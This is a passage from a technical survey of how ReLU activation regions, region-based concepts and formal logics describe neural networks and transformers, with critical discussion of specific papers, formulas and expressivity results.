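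Each formula also predicts the effect of changing an input, as long as the change does not cross a boundary. In network A, the input (0.9, 0.2) is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, from the line x − y = 0.5, where h3 turns off. To estimate this distance for a unit with preactivation z and weights w, Barua and colleagues use

$$\rho = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

For the iris network with three hidden layers, the median distance to the nearest boundary was 0.109 standard deviations, so most explanations held only for small changes to the input. The exact figure is doubtful because the formula uses a unit's own weights, which beyond the first layer give the distance in the previous layer's outputs. Measuring distance in the inputs requires the combined weights for the region.

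### When almost every input has its own region

The number of real inputs that share a region depends heavily on the task. The table gives Barua and colleagues' results for networks with three hidden layers. The last column shows how many of the regions with test examples had no training examples.

| Task | Inputs | Training examples (approx.) | Regions they occupied | Average per region | New regions in the test data |
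|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris species | 4 | 120 | 35 | 3.4 | 2 of 11 |
| wheat varieties | 7 | 168 | 52 | 3.2 | 8 of 25 |
| standing or walking | 6 | 25,600 | 1,226 | 21 | 86 of 722 |
| diabetes | 16 | 203,000 | 1,456 | 139 | 77 of 1,035 |
| spam | 57 | 3,700 | 1,981 | 1.9 | 235 of 507 |

Averages can hide large differences between regions. In the diabetes network, the region with the most test examples held 67% of them with one hidden layer and 5% with three.

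For images, sharing almost disappears. When Barua and colleagues trained networks on the raw pixels of MNIST, they found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per image. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured the same effect with a redundancy ratio. If n examples occupy m regions, the ratio is

$$\frac{n-m}{n},$$

which is 0 when every example has its own region. It was close to 0 for almost all of their well-trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Only very narrow networks placed many images in the same region.

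He and colleagues also tried random points, and most of these did share regions, with a ratio above 0.8. They suggest that training makes regions smaller around the data than elsewhere. But their random points came from a ball of radius 1, while a typical MNIST image, as a list of 784 numbers from 0 to 1, has a length of about 9. The random points were therefore much closer together than the images, which could explain part of the difference.

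Suppose we write a rule of the form "if the activation pattern is P, use formula f" for every region that contains a training image. A new image will almost always have a pattern not on the list, so none of the rules will apply to it. We can add a rule for its region, but only by running the network on the image to find out which units are on. Each rule is exact and covers every point in its region, but hardly any of those points are images that anyone will encounter. With one real image per region, we also can't test a general claim such as "images in this region are 7s with a crossbar".

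### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed treating groups of neighbouring regions as the units of meaning. They call regions "polytopes" and activation patterns "spline codes". They study regions in a hidden layer's activation space, and identify each region by which neurons are on or off in that layer and later ones.

Neighbouring regions should behave similarly because crossing one boundary usually switches one unit. Take a network with one hidden layer and a unit with preactivation z(x) and output weight v. When this unit turns on, the network's formula changes by

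$$v\,z(x).$$

This is zero on the boundary and small near it unless the weights are large. In a deeper network, v is the combined weight of all active paths from the unit to the output. Two regions whose patterns differ in only a few places should therefore usually have similar formulas, and the network may use them for inputs with similar meanings.

They tested this idea on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 Small. GPT-2's units have a smooth activation function, so on-or-off patterns describe them only approximately. For GPT-2, they grouped activation patterns by Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ. One group from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Similar patterns can thus share a meaning even when individual units do not have one. However, the directions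 they found in activation space with a standard method also mostly had a single meaning across many regions, so the results do not favour regions over directions.

For InceptionV1, they also tested whether boundaries are more densely packed between images of different classes. For two images with activations a and b and patterns P(a) and P(b), the density is

$$\frac{\text{Hamming distance between } P(a) \text{ and } P(b)}{\lVert a-b\rVert}.$$

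Dividing by the distance between the activations matters because images of different classes tend to be farther apart. The resulting density of boundaries was slightly higher between classes than within them. This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. Training therefore makes the placement of boundaries reflect the classes to some extent, but such a small average difference does not give any particular boundary a meaning.

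A third test scaled an image's activations up or down. If boundaries mark where a direction stops having its usual meaning, the predicted class should change where boundaries are dense. Scaling down did cross a dense layer of boundaries, but scaling up often changed the class in places with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth its drawbacks. It replaces directions that are supposed to mean the same thing everywhere with directions that are valid only locally, and they had no way to break a description by regions into features that people could understand separately. Some later work uses regions for a more modest purpose. *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, 2026) combines information from many regions to measure how complex networks are and how similar they are to one another, while largely treating their interiors as a black box.

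### Groups of regions and learned concepts

A group of regions can have a meaning that none of its members has alone. In network A, the regions for 101 and 011 together mean "x and y are far apart". The network's Boolean algebra contains every possible group of regions, so finding the meaningful ones requires evidence from outside the algebra.

He and colleagues provide some of that evidence by classifying MNIST images using only their activation patterns. They gave each image the label of the training images with the most similar patterns, and accuracy ranged from 98.6% to 99.5% across five convolutional networks. Grouping the patterns without labels also recovered the digits well for four of the networks, but with only 70% accuracy for the fifth. So even when almost every image has its own region, the regions can still form groups that match the digits. *Clustering-Based Interpretation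 of Deep ReLU Network* (2021) similarly uses the clusters into which a network divides its data, and calculates how important each input is in each cluster.

These groups mostly reflect the classes the networks learned to distinguish. They do not show that a network also has groups for loops or strokes, or which conditions separate a 4 from a 9. However, some combinations of conditions in Snyder and Vishwanath's logical circuits picked out individual digits that the training labels had not distinguished.

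Conditions may also become meaningful if they apply to learned concepts instead of pixels. Barua and colleagues used a convolutional network to turn each image into 128 features, then counted the regions of a small ReLU network that took these features as input. On MNIST, the count fell from almost 10,000 to between 3,227 and 6,623. On Fashion-MNIST, it usually fell by only 10 to 20%, and with one hidden layer it rose from 4,220 to 6,523. Better inputs can therefore put more images in the same region, but the 128 features have no names, so a condition on them is no easier to read than one on pixels. By contrast, the formula for Ciravegna and colleagues' even-digit classifier was readable because each input stood for a known digit.

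In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit regions to the places where a language model's activations cluster, rather than using the network's own boundaries. Each region has a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it. They compared this method with sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a sum of many directions that apply everywhere. Weighted by size, 96% of the parts in the region-based descriptions were interpretable, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the criteria for interpretability differed.

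Neighbouring regions often shared a theme. For 61% of the regions Shafran and colleagues examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. Regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues also tested whether changing an activation's region centre or its position within the region changes the model's answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the centres alone were enough to control which continent the model associated with a place. On multiple-choice questions, using only the centres lowered the score from 80% to 39%, so the position within a region mattered too. These results show that regions can be useful units of explanation, but they are statistical clusters whose boundaries do not come from units switching on or off.

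Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, return to exact half-spaces, but in a language model's final layer, where the conditions have labels. The model gives each token j the score Wⱼ·z + bⱼ, where z is the final activation. Token j scores higher than token k when

$$(W_j-W_k)\cdot z + (b_j-b_k) > 0.$$

The intersection of these half-spaces for all other tokens k is a convex cell where token j has the highest score. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one such cell and a category as a union of cells, so "pet" includes the cells for "dog", "cat" and "bird". They acknowledge that counting regions does not by itself make a network interpretable, and they use the vocabulary to give the regions meaning.

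Each condition clearly means that the model gives one token a higher probability than another. It is less clear that a cell captures a concept. The cell for "dog" contains the activations for which "dog" is the most likely next token. When a model processes a story about a dog, the most likely next token may be "ran", so the activation lies in a different cell even if it represents the dog.

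## Whether the results reach transformers and language models

The exact translations in the earlier sections apply only to networks that are affine on each of their activation regions. Language models are transformers, and several parts of a transformer compute curved functions. Ma and Wolfinger describe half-spaces in a language model's final layer, but these are half-spaces of the last activation vector, which is a highly nonlinear function of the input.

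### Where a transformer stops being piecewise affine

An attention head multiplies each token's vector xᵢ by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the rest of the computation as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(s_{il})},\qquad y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,$$

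where d is the length of the keys. The head's output is yᵢ, up to one more matrix. The scores s multiply one function of the input by another. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights α that add up to 1, and the weights multiply the values, which also depend on the input.

Suppose there are only two tokens, each represented by a single number, x and y, and every weight matrix is the number 1. At the second token, the scores are xy and y², and the head's output is

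$$y+\frac{x-y}{1+\exp(y^2-xy)}.$$

On the input (0.9, 0.2), the head gives x a weight of 0.535 and outputs about 0.574. This function has no kinks, so if it were affine on even a tiny region, it would be affine everywhere, which it isn't. The head therefore has none of the affine regions that a decision structure needs.

Layer normalization is also curved. It rescales a vector to a standard size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become the same vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave normalization out of their formulas but warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how theorists model it.

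The MLP blocks are piecewise affine if they use ReLU, but many language models don't use it. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, and the Llama models use gated units, which multiply the outputs of two layers.

### Multiplying two layers

Villani and McBurney proved a corollary about multiplied layers in the same paper as their result on internal logic. For a single pair of units, the product is

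$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)\;\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x+c).$$

If either unit is off, this is 0. If both are on, it expands to

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)+c\,(w\cdot x)+b\,(v\cdot x)+bc.$$

The first term is quadratic, so fixing which units are on no longer makes the function affine. Villani and McBurney call the result a higher-order form. Their printed formula omits one weight matrix and keeps the biases of units that are off, so it would give bc instead of 0 when both units are off. Correcting these errors doesn't affect the conclusion.

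The next layer loses its half-spaces as well. In the unit square, ReLU(x) · ReLU(y) is just xy. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(xy − 0.25). It is off at (1, 0.1) and at (0.1, 1), but it is on at their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55). The inputs that turn it off do not form a convex set, even though both earlier units are on at all three points. Symbolic execution would produce the condition xy > 0.25, and the standard methods for systems of linear inequalities can't check whether a path with such a condition is feasible. Each further multiplication of layers can double the degree. Attention without the softmax would already have degree three, since it multiplies a query, a key and a value. (The fuzzy logics with product that Heiman and colleagues study can express such polynomials, but not the exponentials in the softmax.)

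### What still holds for one ReLU layer

If an MLP block uses ReLU, every exact translation applies to the block on its own, with half-spaces in the space of its input activations. A block with 768 inputs and 3,072 ReLU units, the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, would have more than 2²⁴⁰⁰ regions if its hyperplanes were in general position.

The block's inputs also come from the rest of the model. Normalization usually comes just before the block and confines these inputs to a curved surface. Some patterns that the block could produce in isolation may therefore never occur in the model. The theory of the block inside the model would then need extra axioms, and the block's weights alone would not be enough to find them.

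We can also hold the attention weights fixed. Villani and McBurney showed that graph networks are piecewise affine when each layer has the form ReLU(AXW + b), where X has one row per point in the graph and A is a fixed matrix that mixes the rows. Attention also computes AXW, but its A depends on X. If we fix both A and the normalization factors at their values for one input, a transformer with ReLU blocks becomes a piecewise affine network.

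The frozen network is guaranteed to be right only for that input. In the two-token example, freezing the weights at the input (0.9, 0.2) gives the formula 0.535x + 0.465y. At (0.8, 0.2), the formula gives 0.521, but the head's output is 0.518. The error is small here, but in a ReLU network a region's formula is exact throughout that region.

### The internal logic of a category

In *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2024) base a claim about logic on this dependence on the input. They use category theory, where a category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows. The arrows in the category of sets are functions, while those in the category PL are only the piecewise linear functions, which here include piecewise affine ones.

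A category's internal logic is a way of reading its constructions as statements. An object is read as a type of thing, and a part of an object as a proposition about things of that type. In the category of sets, the part of the square where x > y is read as the proposition "h1 is on" from network A, and the intersection of two parts is read as two propositions joined by "and".

How much logic a category supports depends on the constructions it has. PL is a pretopos, which has enough constructions to express "and", "or" and "there is". A topos also has, for any two objects, an object whose members are the functions from one to the other, and, for each object, an object whose members are its parts. Its internal logic is therefore higher-order, meaning that it can make statements about all functions or all properties.

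### Transformers in a topos

Villani and McBurney show that every ReLU network gives an arrow in PL. They also define a language for each network, with symbols for its half-space conditions and its affine functions. Unlike the propositional theory in their earlier paper, this language can express what the network outputs. For example, it can express that network A outputs x − y − 0.5 whenever h1 and h3 are on and h2 is off.

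Next, they split attention into two steps. A step called "choose" takes the input and returns a linear function, the one with the attention weights for that input. A step called "eval" then applies this function to the input. Choosing requires an object whose members are functions, and they argue that PL lacks one. Their theorem places transformers in a larger category, the free cocompletion of PL, which is a topos. They conclude that ReLU networks work in a first-order logic, while transformers are "higher-order reasoners". (Elsewhere in the paper, the logic of a pretopos is propositional.)

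The theorem does not support this contrast. By the Yoneda lemma, the larger category adds new objects to PL but no new arrows between the old ones. An arrow from the old input space to the old output space is still a piecewise linear function, and softmax attention isn't one. The proof avoids this restriction by replacing the input space with a constant functor, which in effect keeps the points but discards how they fit together, so any function counts as an arrow.

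For instance, let f be sin x, or a table of random numbers with one entry for every x. Let "choose" send x to the constant function whose value is f(x). Evaluating that function gives f(x), so f has the same two-step form as attention. Villani and McBurney themselves prove that a ReLU network selects an affine formula by region and then applies it, so ReLU networks have this form too. Every ReLU network is also an arrow in the category of sets, which is a topos, so belonging to a topos doesn't distinguish transformers from other networks.

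The higher-order logic is a language mathematicians can use to describe the arrows of a topos. The theorem applies just as well to a transformer with random weights, so we also learn nothing from it about trained models in particular. Someone would have to test a language model to find out whether it can reason about properties of properties.

A further result assigns one Boolean algebra to each feedforward network and a collection of algebras, one per input, to each transformer. This conflicts with the earlier corollary. The construction starts from arrows in PL, where networks A and B are the same arrow because they compute the same function, so both must get the same algebra. Under the earlier corollary, A's algebra has 32 elements and B's has eight. For a single attention layer, each chosen function is linear and has no activation conditions, so its algebra contains only "true" and "false".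 Later ReLU blocks would add conditions, but each algebra would describe a frozen network that is guaranteed to match the model at only one input.

Attention does make a network's weights depend on its input, which is the observation behind the theorem. Villani and McBurney infer from this that explanations of transformers should be local, a reasonable inference that doesn't require a topos.

### A topos built from the wiring

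In *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) use a different topos, built for each network from the connections between its layers. They prove it is equivalent to the category of presheaves on a finite partially ordered set. A presheaf here assigns each layer a set, such as its possible activations, and each connection a map.

If the layers form a simple chain, a truth value in this topos records the layer from which a proposition holds. Network A has an input layer, two hidden layers and an output layer, so a proposition has five possible truth values. It can be true from one of the four layers onward, or never true. Suppose p holds only at the output. The truth value of "not p" must not overlap with that of p, but every truth value except "never true" includes the output, so "not p" is never true. "p or not p" therefore holds only at the output, which breaks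 the classical law that "p or not p" is always true.

These truth values depend on the wiring, not the weights. Giving network A random weights leaves all five unchanged, while network B, with one layer fewer, has four. The weights appear elsewhere in the topos, as an object on which backpropagation acts. Belfiore and Bennequin also add richer languages to the layers, but they describe their text as partly a conjectural framework. Their basic topos precisely describes how information can flow through an architecture. It has little to do with the half-space algebra, although the term "internal logic" is used for both.

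### First-order logic with majority votes

Researchers also study which languages transformers can recognise. A transformer takes a string of symbols of any length and outputs "yes" or "no", and the language it recognises is the set of strings for which it outputs "yes". Researchers look for a logic whose sentences define the same languages.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use first-order logic over positions in the string, with an added majority quantifier M. The formula Mi. φ(i) means that φ holds for at least half of all positions i. One of their examples defines the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's:

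$$\mathsf{M}i.\,a(i)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{M}j.\,b(j)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists k,\ell\,\bigl(a(k)\wedge b(\ell)\wedge \ell<k\bigr).$$

At least half of the symbols are a's and at least half are b's, so there are equally many of each. The last part rules out any b before an a.

They prove that for every log-precision transformer, some sentence of this logic is true of exactly the strings the transformer accepts. Log-precision transformers calculate with a number of bits that grows like the logarithm of n. The proof simulates each component of the transformer with a circuit of logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote, then joins these circuits into one whose depth stays fixed as n grows. Earlier work had shown that such circuits and sentences with majority quantifiers define the same languages.

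Precision matters because a head that attends evenly to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at a fixed number of bits once n is large enough. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) matches fixed-precision transformers with a logic that can count positions but cannot define the language of a's followed by equally many b's. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained transformers have learned a harder version of this language. In practice, the limit is remote because 16-bit numbers allow a head to attend evenly to about 100 million tokens.

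Their theorem implies that, for any input, there are two whole numbers, definable from the input in first-order logic, such that the transformer's answer is a single bit of their quotient. One long division therefore gives the answer, but this is not a plausible description of how a language model works.

The 2022 theorem translates transformers into sentences of the logic but not the reverse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences match no transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, get an exact match by adding blank tokens to the input. For a formula with k variables, they add nᵏ blanks, one for every way of assigning positions to the variables, so a formula with two variables and a text of 100 tokens needs 10,000 blanks. Each layer then evaluates one level of the formula. This result assumes averaging hard attention,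 in which a head attends equally to the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest. A softmax can approximate this for a fixed length, but the approximation breaks down on longer strings.

### A logic of the past

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, keep the softmax and get an exact match with a much weaker logic. They assume fixed precision, no information about positions, and attention only to strictly earlier tokens. Their logic is propositional logic with one addition, the operator ◇, which means "at some earlier position". Evaluated just after the end of a string, the formula

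$$\Diamond\bigl(c\wedge\Diamond(b\wedge\Diamond a)\bigr)$$

holds if the string contains an a, later a b, and later still a c.

In the translation from formulas to transformers, each part of the formula has one entry in every token's vector, which is 1 where that part is true and 0 where it is false. The MLP blocks compute "and", "or" and "not". For ◇ψ, which is true when ψ is true at some earlier position, a head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier positions where ψ is true. If there are too many of them, the weights round to zero and the head wrongly outputs 0. A second layer corrects this by attending only to earlier positions where ψ is true and the first layer output 1. There can't be many of these, because the first layer outputs 0 once ψ has been true too often, so the second layer's weights don't round to zero.

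The logic can express "the first symbol is a", as ◇(a ∧ ¬◇true), but not "the last symbol is a", because ◇ cannot pick out the nearest earlier position. Which logic matches depends on the kind of attention. Under similar assumptions, but with heads that attend to exactly one position, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a match with full first-order logic over the order of positions.

More recent papers extend the approach to other designs. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) matches models with separate parts for reading and writing to a new temporal logic, with or without a final softmax. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) compares types of attention using fragments of temporal logic, including one with an operator for "at the previous position". *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) does the same for state space models,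 an alternative to transformers. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) uses Li and Cotterell's logic to study how well transformers generalise from training strings.

### Finite precision makes everything propositional

A real computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so each bit of a network's output is a true-or-false function of the bits of its input, and some propositional formula expresses that function. Heiman and colleagues note that Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto used Boolean network logic, a propositional logic with recursion, to work this out for recurrent networks with floating-point numbers, and that they later worked it out for feedforward networks.

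Suppose network A reads x and y as two-bit numbers, so that each can be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The output is positive only if one is 0.75 and the other is 0. With x₁, x₀, y₁ and y₀ for the bits, the condition is

$$(x_1\wedge x_0\wedge\neg y_1\wedge\neg y_0)\;\vee\;(\neg x_1\wedge\neg x_0\wedge y_1\wedge y_0).$$

The same argument covers softmax, normalization and gated units. For a fixed maximum text length, a propositional formula can describe an entire language model exactly. But the formula's variables stand for bits, not half-space conditions, and the formula changes whenever the number format does.

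### When the model writes out its reasoning

Most of these results concern a single pass through the model, but language models often write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back as additional input. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 proof does not cover this case, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey shows how much difference a chain of thought makes. AC⁰ is the class of languages that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can recognise using "and", "or" and "not" gates, and TC⁰ adds majority gates.

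| Attention | Bits of precision | Chain of thought | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax | fixed | none | only those in AC⁰ |
| softmax | about log n | none | only those in TC⁰ |
| averaging hard attention | about log n | polynomial in n | exactly those decidable in polynomial time |
| softmax | about log n | unlimited | any that a Turing machine can recognise |

A limit on a single pass is therefore not a limit on what a language model can work out in writing.

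### Theorems about architectures and findings about models

A theorem of the form "every transformer of this kind matches some sentence" applies to trained and untrained models alike. If no sentence of the logic defines a language, training cannot produce a transformer of that kind that recognises the language at every length. The converse, that every sentence matches some transformer, only guarantees that suitable weights exist. Neither result shows which sentence a particular model matches or whether the model evaluates that sentence step by step. The 13-head circuit in Gemma-2-9B is a finding about how a particular model works. It came from interventions on that model during a single task, and no theorem about transformers implies it.

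Merrill and Sabharwal hope that their logic could help people interpret models, because each part of a sentence in the logic is a condition on the input, as in a decision tree. They leave translating real models to future work. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting such theorems to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

Li and Cotterell trained small transformers that meet their assumptions, using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. The transformers' best runs reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages that the past-only logic can define, and between 52% and 90% on the seven that it cannot. However, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 100% on every language in its best run.

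The agreement is striking, but the theorem does not predict it. For any finite range of lengths, some formula of the logic gives the right answers, so a large enough transformer could have succeeded on strings of up to 500 symbols. Li and Cotterell also note that their 32-bit numbers were precise enough for the transformers to attend to every position in these strings. The failures are therefore evidence about what training tends to find.

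They also tested transformers trained to predict the next symbol in languages defined by finite automata, checking whether a linear classifier could read the automaton's current state from the transformer's activations. The classifier separated the states for two languages within the logic. For one language outside it, the transformer's predictions were up to 98.3% accurate, but the states remained mixed together in its activations, and even a non-linear classifier could not separate them perfectly.
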